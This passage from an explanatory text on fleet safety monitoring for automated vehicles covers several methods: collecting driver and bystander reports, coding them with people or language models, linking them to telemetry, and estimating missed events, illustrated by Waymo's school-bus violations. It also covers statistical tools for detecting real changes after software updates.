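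Another feature of v14.3.3 may discourage interventions. The car shows how far it has driven without one, and Tesla's app displays the owner's longest streak. A driver close to a personal record has a small incentive to delay taking over, which would reduce safety while making the intervention rate look better.

### Designing a better prompt

Electrek recommends a dismiss button and a timeout, arguing that drivers who want to help will still answer. A manufacturer could go further. Here is one possible design for the hypothetical fleet, with the drawbacks of each choice.

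When the driver takes over, the car saves a clip without showing a prompt. The driver can press a button on the steering wheel and speak, or wait until the car is parked, when the screen shows the time, a small map and a question about why the driver took over there. A parked driver can answer safely, although Electrek criticised Tesla's menu for staying on the screen in Park.

Waiting until the drive ends to ask about a takeover loses some detail, since the driver may forget what happened or leave the car in a hurry. A driver who took over six times also won't want to answer six questions, so the car could ask about two takeovers chosen at random, and analysts would count each answer three times. Passengers can also see the map, which some drivers will dislike.

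The choices include "nothing was wrong". Drivers in a hurry will learn that this is the easiest answer and sometimes choose it when there was a real fault. Reviewers can estimate how often this happens by watching a random sample of clips with that label. If 4 out of 200 show a dangerous error, about 2% of the "nothing was wrong" answers are seriously misleading.

Drivers can also close the question without answering, which leaves gaps. In the example of 1,000 takeovers, suppose the 300 drivers who tapped at random close it instead. The remaining 700 answers include 35 critical takeovers, or 5%, which is the true share. The estimate is reliable only if the drivers who don't answer took over for the same reasons as the others, and a badly shaken driver may be the least willing to answer. But analysts can at least see that answers are missing and investigate why, while they can't tell a random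 tap from a real answer.

Drivers can use a free-text or voice field to report something the preset options don't cover. These reports are expensive to process, and a voice note may record passengers who haven't agreed to be recorded.

Finally, the car prompts the driver for feedback after some trips in which nobody intervened. The answers can reveal faults that the driver noticed but tolerated, such as passing cyclists too closely. If each car in the hypothetical fleet makes two trips a day, the fleet makes 100,000 trips a day. Prompting after a random one in 200 trips would mean 500 prompts a day, or about one per driver every 100 days.

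The car has to select these trips before they begin and store the video, which takes up 4.5 GB for a 15-minute trip, until the driver answers. Most drivers will reply that nothing happened, but analysts need those replies for comparison, just as they need random clips.

### Passengers, dealers, regulators and people outside the car

Passengers in a driverless taxi can't take over, so the company has to collect their feedback in other ways. A rating in the app identifies the car and the trip, but two stars may mean a frightening turn, a long wait or a dirty seat. A call to the support line during the ride is more informative because the passenger is describing something that has just happened, and the call's start time helps engineers find it in the recording. But support lines need staff day and night, and passengers will probably call more readily about a car that has stopped than about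 one that drove slightly too close to a cyclist.

Technicians at dealers and service centres can inspect the car itself. They may find a misaligned camera, which would explain braking that the software team couldn't account for. But repair records usually give the date of the visit, which may be weeks after the event. If the technician can't reproduce the fault, the record may contain little more than a note saying so.

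Owners who distrust the manufacturer, or feel that it has ignored them, can complain to the regulator. In the United States, NHTSA takes complaints from the public and publishes them without the owner's name or the complete vehicle identification number. In February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking over nine months, it opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Teslas. The number of complaints had risen to 758 by May.

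The number of complaints more than doubled in about three months, but the cars may not have braked needlessly twice as often, because owners had also learned from news of the investigation what to call the problem and where to report it. Nobody knows what share of affected owners complain, so a manufacturer can't convert these complaints into a rate per 100,000 km. It can still look for places, speeds or weather conditions that recur in the complaints and search its telemetry for them.

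Police officers are trained to recognise traffic violations, but until recently those in California could do little about a car with no driver. In September 2025, an officer in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn and could only notify the company. Under rules that took effect on 1 July 2026, police can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company, according to Teslarati. The company must report each incident to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if there was a collision. The reports include a time and a place, but they cover only violations that an officer sees.

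Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have no account or app through which to report to the manufacturer. Some belong to an institution that can collect evidence for them, as Austin's school district did with Waymo's cars, but most would need a public telephone line or website of the kind Perren and colleagues suggested. It should record where and when the event happened, which way the car was going and what the car looked like, because few people manage to read the number plate.

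These details may be enough to find the car. The hypothetical fleet drives 25,000 hours a day with the system on, so on average about 1,040 cars across a whole country are using it at any moment. A junction and a ten-minute window will usually match one car or none. But the company has to search its customers' location histories to find the car, so it should limit who can run such searches and log each search.

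A bystander also can't normally tell whether the system was driving, and many reports will turn out to be about a human driver. Mercedes-Benz received permission in California and Nevada in 2023 to fit turquoise lamps that light up while its Level 3 system is driving. Such lamps would help people report the right events, but they may also lead some to blame the system for any movement they dislike.

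### Turning comments into counts

Before analysts can count complaints written in people's own words, they have to sort them into categories, which researchers call coding. They start with a codebook, which defines each category and gives examples of comments that belong in it and comments that don't. For instance, a comment might count as safety-related if the car hit something, or if somebody had to brake, steer or step aside to avoid a collision. That definition includes "It pulled out and a van had to brake" but excludes "It waited forever at the roundabout", unless the writer adds that another car nearly ran into the back of it.

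Two people then code the same comments without seeing each other's decisions. Suppose they code 200 comments from the hypothetical fleet, and each marks 60 (30%) as safety-related.

| | Coder B: safety-related | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: safety-related** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Coder A: other** | 15 | 125 | 140 |
| **Total** | 60 | 140 | 200 |

They agree on 45 + 125 = 170 comments, which is 85%. Two people who each marked 30% of the comments as "safety-related" at random, and the rest as "other", would still agree on 58% by chance, because both would choose "safety-related" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the comments and "other" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

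Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In a widely used guide, Landis and Koch (1977) call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though they admitted that their divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in text analysis, asks for at least 0.80 on a similar measure and accepts values down to 0.667 only for tentative conclusions, so 0.64 falls short of his standard.

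The stricter view makes more sense here. Of the 75 comments that at least one coder marked as safety-related, both coders marked only 45. If the manufacturer had employed only coder A, it would have missed 15 comments that coder B considered safety-related. The coders should discuss the 30 comments on which they disagreed, rewrite the definitions that caused the disagreements, and test the new codebook on new comments. Until they agree more often, an engineer can read every comment that either of them marked.

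Kappa is harder to interpret when a category is rare. Suppose each coder marks only 10 of the 200 comments, with 5 in common. They now agree on 95% of all comments, but chance would give 90.5%, so kappa falls to 0.47. Analysts should publish the whole table, because neither the percentage nor kappa alone shows how many serious comments one coder would have missed.

### Language models as coders

Two people can code 200 comments in an afternoon, but not the many thousands that a large fleet produces. When Tesla introduced voice notes, Not a Tesla App assumed in *FSD Beta v11* that the company would transcribe them automatically so that engineers could search them. A language model can also use the codebook to assign each transcript a category.

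In an encouraging early study, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT label tweets and news articles, for example by topic. It was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than paid crowd workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. But they measured accuracy only on texts that two trained assistants had labelled the same way, which left out the ambiguous texts that are hardest to label.

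Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) found much more variation when they gave GPT-4 27 labelling tasks from published social science research. In nine of these tasks, either most of the texts it assigned to a category didn't belong there, or it missed most of those that did. Today's models are far more capable and probably make fewer mistakes. Neither study used comments from drivers, though, and results vary between tasks, so a manufacturer has to test the model on comments from its own drivers.

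To audit the model, people need to check some of the comments it rejected as well as some it flagged. Suppose the hypothetical fleet produces 10,000 comments a month and the model marks 1,000 as safety-related. Reviewers who can't see the model's labels read a random 200 of the 1,000 and judge 160 (80%) to be safety-related, which suggests that about 800 of the 1,000 are. They also read a random 500 of the other 9,000 and find 10 (2%) that are safety-related, which suggests that the model missed about 180.

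The month therefore had about 980 safety-related comments, of which the model found 82%. Its total of 1,000 was close only because about 200 false alarms nearly offset about 180 misses. The estimate of 180 misses is rough, since finding 10 in a sample of 500 is consistent with about 90 to 330 in the whole group. If reviewers had checked only the flagged comments, they could not have estimated the misses at all.

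Transcription adds errors that this audit will miss if reviewers read only the transcripts. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found that five commercial speech recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers, compared with 19% for white speakers. Newer systems are better, but reviewers should still listen to some of the original recordings, including notes from people with different accents and from noisy motorway drives. Otherwise the manufacturer may overlook a fault reported by people whose accents the software transcribes badly.

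The manufacturer should also use the same version of the model when it compares one month with the next. When it switches versions, it can run the previous month's comments through both. If the new version flags 1,150 of the same 10,000 comments instead of 1,000, a 15% rise in safety complaints the following month may be due entirely to the switch and not to any change in the cars.

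## Combining telemetry with what people report

Suppose safety-related comments in the hypothetical fleet of 50,000 cars rise by 15% in a month when the rate of hard braking stays level. Drivers may have noticed something that doesn't set off any trigger, or they may be complaining more about the same driving. Analysts have to compare the comments with the recordings to find out which.

### Which source comes first

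Researchers in health and education often combine numbers with interviews, an approach they call mixed-methods research. John Creswell and Vicki Plano Clark, in their textbook *Designing and Conducting Mixed Methods Research* (2018), describe three basic designs, which differ mainly in the order of the work.

In an explanatory sequential design, researchers collect numbers first and then interview people to explain them. Suppose telemetry shows that drivers in the hypothetical fleet switch the system off at small roundabouts four times as often as at large ones. The clips look fine, because the car slows, waits for a gap and goes. Interviewers use the telemetry to pick ten drivers who nearly always switch the system off at small roundabouts and ten who never do. The first ten say the car waits so long that people behind them sound their horns. The engineers had looked for dangerous entries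 but had no metric for waiting time. A problem that doesn't show up in the numbers goes uninvestigated, which is the weakness of collecting them first.

An exploratory sequential design starts with what people report and uses it to decide what to measure. Suppose six drivers report that the car drifts towards lorries as it passes them. Engineers define a drift as a movement of more than 20 cm towards a lorry alongside. Most of the old video is gone, so they send the cars a small program that counts drifts from then on. In a week, the fleet passes lorries 300,000 times and drifts 4,500 times. One car model accounts for a fifth of the passes but 4,000 of the drifts, a rate of 6.7% compared with 0.2% for the other models, which six reports could not have shown. But the design depends on somebody noticing and reporting the problem, and with a careless definition the program might also count cars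 that are only following a bend.

In a convergent design, researchers collect both kinds of data over the same period, analyse them separately and then compare the results. Suppose an update makes the car brake more gently for people on crossings. Hard braking falls by 10%, but in the same month's survey drivers complain that the car now creeps towards pedestrians. Both results can be right, since a car that brakes softly keeps rolling for longer. The two teams of analysts should write down their findings before they see each other's. Otherwise, people who know that hard braking has fallen may dismiss the complaints. This design costs the most, and a monthly survey is too slow for a fault that could kill someone, so a fleet search for such a fault should start on the first credible report.

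The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also recommends combining the two sources in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which is voluntary guidance for AI systems of all kinds. Under Measure 3.3, organisations should set up ways for users and affected communities to report problems, and integrate these into the metrics they use to evaluate the system. For a driving system, affected communities would include pedestrians and schoolchildren. Under Govern 5.1, organisations should have policies on collecting and prioritising feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system. Under Manage 4.1, their monitoring plans should include ways to capture and evaluate what users report. The framework doesn't prescribe a method, so a company could claim to follow it by plotting complaints and crashes on the same chart without checking whether a complaint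 and a recording relate to the same event.

### Linking a report to a recording

To link a report to telemetry, an analyst first needs to know which car was involved. A report sent from the car or the owner's app identifies it, but for a bystander's report the analyst has to search by place and time.

The analyst then looks for a recording from about the right time. People round times and misremember them, but this matters less once the analyst knows which car it was. Each car in the hypothetical fleet brakes hard about once every 25 days, so if a driver remembers only the day, there is roughly a 4% chance that the car also braked hard that day for an unrelated reason. An average ten-minute window contains about 14 hard brakings across the fleet, and if the analyst knows neither the car nor the place, the report could describe any of them.

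An analyst also has to watch the clip to check that it matches the report. If the driver describes a lorry cutting in and the clip shows an empty road, the analyst may have the wrong clip, or the driver may be thinking of another day. The analyst should record whether the link between report and clip is certain, probable or rejected, so that colleagues can later repeat a calculation without the doubtful links.

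The record needs the software version the car was running at the time of the event. Suppose a driver complains on Friday about Tuesday's braking, and the car received an update on Wednesday night. If the database stamps the complaint with Friday's version, a fault in the old software will count against the new version. This error is most likely in the first days after an update, when engineers are watching the new version most closely.

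NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo during the school bus investigation, is in effect a good template for combining telemetry with reports. For each incident, NHTSA asks for the vehicle identification number, the exact version of the driving system, the local time, the GPS position and the time of any request for remote help. It asks for the incident date and the report date separately. The video must run from at least 30 seconds before a possible violation to 30 seconds after it, alongside a synchronised display of the car's planned path and the movements it predicted for others. NHTSA also asks how Waymo first learned of each incident, and how many times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus.

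The letter tells Waymo to count several reports of one incident separately, which helps show how the company learned of it. To calculate a rate, analysts have to merge those reports. Otherwise, one braking event that upset the driver, a passenger and a cyclist would count as three.

Often there is no recording, for example because the event set off no trigger. Analysts can still check the car's distance totals to see whether the system was on that day, look for clips from other cars at the same spot, and ask the person for dashcam footage. They can also set a trigger that makes every car record at that place for the next two weeks. If the fault is in the road layout or the map, another car will probably have the same problem there.

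If none of this works, the report should stay in the database as unverified. Suppose that of 100 reports, recordings support 70 and contradict 10, and the other 20 have no recording. An analyst who treats those 20 as mistaken will conclude that 30% of reports are wrong. Of the 80 reports that could be checked, 10 were wrong, or 12.5%.

### When telemetry and people disagree

A telemetry alarm here means that a trigger or threshold has flagged an event. There are four cases, depending on whether there was an alarm and whether a person reported the event.

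| Telemetry | People | What it may mean | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | **Report** | A real fault, unless the person is only repeating a warning that the car displayed | Confirm it on video and search the fleet for similar events |
| **Alarm** | **No report** | Nobody noticed, nobody had a way to report it, or the car was right to brake | Review the clip; if the fault is real, ask the driver what they saw |
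| **No alarm** | **Report** | The trigger or the sensors missed it, or the person misread normal driving or blamed the wrong car | Look for any recording, ask for details and consider a new trigger |
| **No alarm** | **No report** | Nothing happened, or both sources missed it | Review random clips, ask about ordinary trips and estimate the missed events |

Suppose a cyclist complains that a car passed half a metre away, and the car's log gives the distance as 1.4 m. It is better to measure the gap on the video, using the known width of the lane, than to average the two figures or trust the log. No evidence supports the average, 0.95 m, and trusting the log would not reveal an error, because the perception software that may have misjudged the distance also wrote the log. If the gap was half a metre, the car may have a misaligned camera, and its other logged distances are suspect too. If it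 was 1.4 m, the cyclist may have been frightened by the car's speed, which engineers could reduce.

Mixed-methods researchers treat conflicts between measurements and what people report as results to explain. Fetters, Curry and Creswell (2013) distinguish findings that confirm each other, add to each other or conflict. Moffatt and colleagues (2006) found a conflict in a trial of welfare advice for 126 people aged 60 or over. The questionnaires gave little sign that the advice improved health or social outcomes, but 25 of the participants described wide-ranging benefits in interviews. The researchers checked, among other things, whether those interviewed resembled the other participants and whether the questionnaires measured the benefits the interviewees described. Analysts of driving data can ask the same questions. If drivers complain about creeping and the telemetry shows only a fall in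 hard braking, the two sources are measuring different things.

A telemetry alarm that no driver reported deserves as much attention as a complaint that telemetry didn't flag. If a car with a driver assistance system runs a red light and the driver doesn't report it, the driver may not have been watching. In that case, the software has a fault that the driver can't be relied on to catch.

### Estimating what both sources missed

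The overlap between the two sources gives some information about the fourth case. Suppose that in one month, telemetry finds 400 occasions when a car in the hypothetical fleet passed within a metre of a cyclist. Drivers and cyclists report 60 such events, and 40 events are in both lists. Together the lists contain 400 + 60 − 40 = 420 distinct events.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of a second catch carries the mark. This is called capture–recapture. Here, the reports are the second catch. Telemetry had found 40 of the 60 reported events, or two thirds. If it finds two thirds of all such events, then its 400 are two thirds of the total:

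total = found by telemetry × reported by people ÷ in both = 400 × 60 ÷ 40 = 600

About 600 − 420 = 180 events appear in neither source. Because only 40 events appear in both, chance alone gives the total a 95% interval of roughly 500 to 700, or about 80 to 280 missed events.

The formula assumes that the two sources are independent, so people are equally likely to report an event whether or not telemetry caught it. This assumption often fails because the most alarming events are the easiest for both sources to catch. The next table shows a fleet with the same counts of 400, 60 and 40 but a different true total.

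| | Closer than 50 cm | 50 cm to 1 m | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True number** | 250 | 500 | 750 |
| **Found by telemetry** | 200 (80%) | 200 (40%) | 400 |
| **Reported by people** | 40 (16%) | 20 (4%) | 60 |
| **In both** | 32 | 8 | 40 |

The simple estimate is still 600, but the true number is 750, so the sources missed 330 events rather than the 180 that the estimate implies. Analysts can correct this by estimating each group separately, which gives 200 × 40 ÷ 32 = 250 very close passes and 200 × 20 ÷ 8 = 500 others, for the correct total of 750. This requires knowing the distance in every event, including those that only a person reported, and the estimate for the other passes rests on an overlap of just eight events.

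The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the car displays "clip saved" when a trigger fires, and some drivers decide they needn't report the event. If this cuts the reports from 60 to 40 and the overlap from 40 to 20, the estimate rises to 800. Poor linking also raises the estimate. If analysts fail to match 10 of the original 40 shared events, the estimate is again 800.

Reports that the car requests can't be used in the estimate. If the car requests an explanation only after a trigger fires, as with a menu that appears after an intervention, every report will match a recording. The estimated total will then equal the telemetry count, so telemetry will seem to miss nothing. The estimate also leaves out events that neither source could have caught, such as a close pass in the dark that the software doesn't detect and the cyclist has no way to report. If reports are unprompted and carefully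 linked to recordings, the estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless Waymo car coming out of a side street beside a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a local station, WXIA-TV, aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus that month.

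NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its file listed one incident, which the agency had learned of from the media, and no complaints from the public or reports from the manufacturer. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

The Austin school district then searched for more cases, as the exploratory design recommends. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The Atlanta incident prompted the district to review the footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. It found 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November. None of the bus drivers had told the district about them, although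 they are professionals and were sitting a few metres away. This may be because illegal passes are routine for them, since Austin still records a little over 7,000 a year.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could now wrongly determine that the car was blocking the bus and drive it on to get out of the way. Waymo says "field monitoring" identified the first known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded. In October, its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and Waymo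 installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

Waymo also wrote to Austin ISD on 5 November to say that updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened since Waymo's letter. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and demanded that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours.

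The dates don't quite support that conclusion. The last of the 19 violations was on or before 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix, so all five cars may still have had the old software. Knowing which version each car was running would have settled the question. On the day Waymo began installing the updates, it told the district that they were in place, so it is partly to blame for the confusion.

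Waymo refused to suspend service. It said it believed its cars now handled these encounters better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo would file a recall for any fix. Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to file one. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the November update. It officially recorded that fix and didn't add another.

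The violations continued after the fix. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that there had been 20 by 5 December. In December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. A district official told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed the test. By mid-January the district counted 24, one more than Blad reported later that month. Five violations in roughly six school weeks is a lower rate than the 1.5 a week the district had calculated in November. The fix may have helped, but with so few violations the difference could be chance.

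The best-documented of the later events happened on 12 January 2026, when a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a bus had no active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, states that the car was empty and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Four cars with human drivers went past while it waited, the last just before the remote worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove on, and the car behind it followed.

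This event had a different cause from the one the recall addressed. The November update stopped cars from prioritising other vehicles' progress over staying stopped for a bus, but it could not prevent a person in Michigan from giving a wrong answer. The car also needed a person to confirm whether the bus's signals were active, even though its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were extended, which suggests that the software could not recognise the signals with enough confidence.

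There may have been other causes too. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that the recall's explanation doesn't fit many of the videos, in which the car never visibly stops or even slows. According to Blad, Atlanta's nine violations go back to May 2025, and the August release can't explain any that happened before 20 August. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. The district's other seven violations may have happened earlier, had another cause, or never led to a citation that reached Waymo.

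Koopman also disputes that Waymo's cars do better than people. He divides Austin's 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 cars to get 12 per 100 cars, and estimates around 1 per 100 for human drivers. This comparison is too harsh, because a robotaxi drives all day. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles imply 1,000 miles a week per car, perhaps four times what a typical American car covers. Adjusting for distance would cut the gap from twelvefold to about threefold. A fair comparison would count violations per bus encountered, but neither Koopman nor Waymo gives that figure.

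The NTSB's report of 3 March 2026 does not determine the probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the full investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean it ends in early 2027.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query to examine whether Waymo's fix had worked. NHTSA said most incidents came after the fix, which is hard to reconcile with Austin's public count, in which 19 of 24 came before 17 November 2025. NHTSA must have information about incidents outside Austin, incidents after January, or incidents in Waymo's own files. If its total includes all of Austin's 19, at least 20 incidents came after the fix.

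The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents happened after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the 13 school weeks before the fix and 21 in the 35 or so school weeks since. The weekly rate would have fallen by about 60%, and the rate per car by even more if the fleet had grown. But the company's cars would still have illegally passed a school bus more than once every two school weeks, on average, after it reported that the defect was fixed.

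**What remains unknown.** The public record says little about how Waymo's own monitoring performed, and most of what it does say comes from Waymo.

| Question | Documented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **How did Waymo first learn of the fault?** | It credits "field monitoring" with finding a case on 22 September | Whether that means a trigger, a passenger or the news, and whether this was the Atlanta event of the same date |
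| **Did it track a rate?** | Engineers analysed rising rates in October | The rates, any alarm threshold, and whether the work began before NHTSA's investigation |
| **How much did it catch?** | It knew of 12 related citations | How many events it found without a citation, and how many of Austin's 19 it already knew about |
| **Did it check its remote workers?** | One worker gave a wrong answer on 12 January | How often this happens, and whether anyone reviews a sample of their answers |

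Koopman believes that Waymo should have known about the problem before the Atlanta video and that it acted only under public pressure. The recall report is consistent with that view, but also with Waymo finding the fault itself and taking about five weeks to approve a fix.

Waymo's answers to NHTSA's letter could decide between them. Bus cameras work independently of the car's sensors, so the share of Austin's 19 violations that Waymo found before anyone reported them to the company would be a good estimate of how much its monitoring catches there. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on a small blog, says that NHTSA's filing lists eight Austin citations but marks both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential.

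## Detecting a real change in the numbers

The hypothetical fleet of 50,000 cars brakes unnecessarily 20 times a day on average, but the count is exactly 20 on only about one day in eleven. If analysts see 30 events the day after an update, they have to decide whether the rise was caused by the update or by chance.

### How much a count varies by chance

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ events a day, the probability of exactly k events is

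P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical day's count lies from the average, is √λ. For an average of 20 it is about 4.5, and about two thirds of days have between 16 and 24 events. Adding up the formula for 30 events and above gives 2.2%, so the hypothetical fleet would have about eight such days a year with no fault at all.

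A week of data is much stronger evidence. The expected count for the fleet is 140 events, with a standard deviation of √140, or about 12. After the faulty update, the fleet has about 210 events, almost six standard deviations more than expected. Chance alone would produce a count that high in about one week in 50 million.

These figures make high counts look rarer than they are if the average changes from day to day. Fog, for example, might affect thousands of cars on the same morning. Suppose weather moves the hypothetical fleet's average up and down with a standard deviation of 5. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) then rises from 20 to 20 + 25 = 45, and about one day in eleven has 30 or more events. Analysts can check for this by comparing the variance with the average in old data, since the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. With the larger variance, the week of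 210 is still about four standard deviations above average if each day's weather is independent. But fog can last all week, which weakens the evidence.

### Releasing an update in stages

Many manufacturers send an update to a few cars first. How long they should wait before sending it to the rest depends on the errors they will accept. Suppose engineers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate hasn't risen, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call 80% power. If the faulty rate is r times the old one, the test has to run for long enough that the old software would have produced about

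((1.645 + 0.84 × √r) ÷ (r − 1))²

events. The 1.645 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. For a rise by half, r is 1.5 and the answer is 29 events. The formula assumes that engineers know the old rate well, and it is only rough when the answer is small. The table applies it to unneeded braking in the hypothetical fleet.

| True change in the rate | Events needed at the old rate | All 50,000 cars | 10,000 cars | 1,000 cars |
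|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doubles** | 8 | 10 hours | 2 days | 20 days |
| **Rises by half** | 29 | 1.4 days | 7 days | 72 days |
| **Rises by a tenth** | 640 | 32 days | 160 days | 4.4 years |

The faulty update causes about 14 extra brakings before engineers detect it, whether it goes to the whole fleet or to a small release of 1,000 cars. Across the whole fleet it causes 10 extra a day, so detection takes about a day and a half. On 1,000 cars it causes 0.2 extra a day, so detection takes 72 days. The total is the same because engineers need a certain number of bad events to recognise the fault, however many cars produce them.

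A small release limits the harm done after a fault is detected. If engineers need ten days to confirm the fault and withdraw the update, the whole fleet would brake unnecessarily another 100 times, compared with twice for 1,000 cars. A small release also limits the harm from unexpected faults. If an update caused one death per 10 million km, the expected number of deaths in ten days would be one across the whole fleet and 0.02 across 1,000 cars. Engineers would recognise such a fault before it had caused 29 deaths.

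Caution also has a downside when the update is a repair. If the fleet brakes unnecessarily 30 times a day and the update would reduce this to 20, then during a 72-day test on 1,000 cars, the other 49,000 will brake unnecessarily about 700 more times than they would have with the update.

A compromise is to release the update to 1,000 cars for three days, which is long enough to reveal only gross faults, and then to 10,000 cars for a week. Together these stages cover the 29 events. If withdrawing the update took a further ten days, that delay would add 20 extra brakings instead of 100. Engineers should choose the first cars at random, because employees or enthusiasts may drive on different roads. They should compare these cars with the rest of the fleet over the same days so that both groups have the same weather.

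*Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) proposes making such monitoring a condition of approval. A company that passes the assessment would have to upload detailed driving data during the first deployment.

### Adding up evidence day by day

Perren and colleagues suggest combining roughly 6 to 12 months of data to judge trends in safety performance. This may suit a regulator, but in six months the faulty update would cause about 1,800 extra brakings. Testing each day's count separately would instead cause false alarms. At the 5% level, the hypothetical fleet's analysts would investigate any day with 29 or more events, and chance alone would produce about one such day a month.

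The cumulative sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids both problems by carrying evidence over from one day to the next. Each day, the analyst updates a running total S:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + today's count − k)

An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. The reference value k lies about halfway between the normal count and the count that analysts want to detect, so here it is 25. On normal days the count is usually below 25, so S falls back to zero. After the faulty update, S grows by an average of 5 a day. In the next table, h is 15 and the update arrives at the start of day 4.

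| Day | Unneeded brakings | Count − 25 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 21 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 31 | +6 | 6 |
| 5 | 24 | −1 | 5 |
| 6 | 33 | +8 | 13 |
| 7 | 32 | +7 | 20 (alarm) |

The chart raises an alarm on the fourth day after the update, which is about the average delay for this rise, even though no single day's count is extraordinary. At a steady rate of 20 events a day, it gives a false alarm roughly once a decade. A rule based on single days would need a threshold of 38 events in a day to give false alarms as rarely, and it would take 11 days on average to detect the fault. Lowering h to 10 would shorten the chart's delay by about a day, but false alarms would come about every 15 months.

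k has to be smaller on days when the fleet drives less. A k of 25 corresponds to 2.5 events per 100,000 km, so on a Sunday when the fleet covers 700,000 km, analysts subtract 17.5. In this example, 2.5 is also the limit in the safety case. If the rate settled at 2.4, just below the limit, S would still rise at times and eventually cause an alarm, though it might take weeks.

### Hundreds of charts at once

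A manufacturer that follows 20 measures in 10 regions for 3 software versions has 600 charts. If each chart gives one false alarm a decade, the team will investigate about one a week. If the team instead tests all 600 figures weekly at the 5% level, it can expect 30 false alarms a week, and engineers will soon stop reading them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. For the week's 600 tests, the threshold for each is 0.05 ÷ 600, or about 0.008%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the week at 5% or less. At this stricter threshold, detecting a 50% rise in the event rate with 80% power requires enough driving to produce about 92 events at the old rate, instead of 29. The whole fleet drives that much in under five days, but one region and version with a thirtieth of the driving would need about 138 days.

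That is too slow for a serious fault, so it makes sense to reserve the correction for the long list of minor measures. For unneeded braking across the whole fleet, and a few other measures that engineers have chosen in advance, occasional false alarms are acceptable in exchange for faster detection. For the rest, a less demanding approach is to treat the week's 30 alarms as provisional and retest only those measures on the following week's data. One or two alarms would recur by chance, whereas a real fault large enough to detect reliably the first time would probably appear again.

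Statistical corrections should not apply to an event that is unacceptable on its own. If a video shows a car driving through a red light towards a pedestrian, the incident needs an investigation even if the rate of red-light violations hasn't changed.

### Comparing like with like

A change far too large to be due to chance may still not be caused by the software. Suppose the manufacturer of the hypothetical fleet releases a new version mainly in large cities, and analysts compare it with the previous one after each has driven 10 million km.

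| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| **Motorways** | 80 brakings in 8 million km (1.0 per 100,000 km) | 36 in 4 million km (0.9) |
| **City streets** | 120 in 2 million km (6.0) | 324 in 6 million km (5.4) |
| **All roads** | 200 in 10 million km (2.0) | 360 in 10 million km (3.6) |

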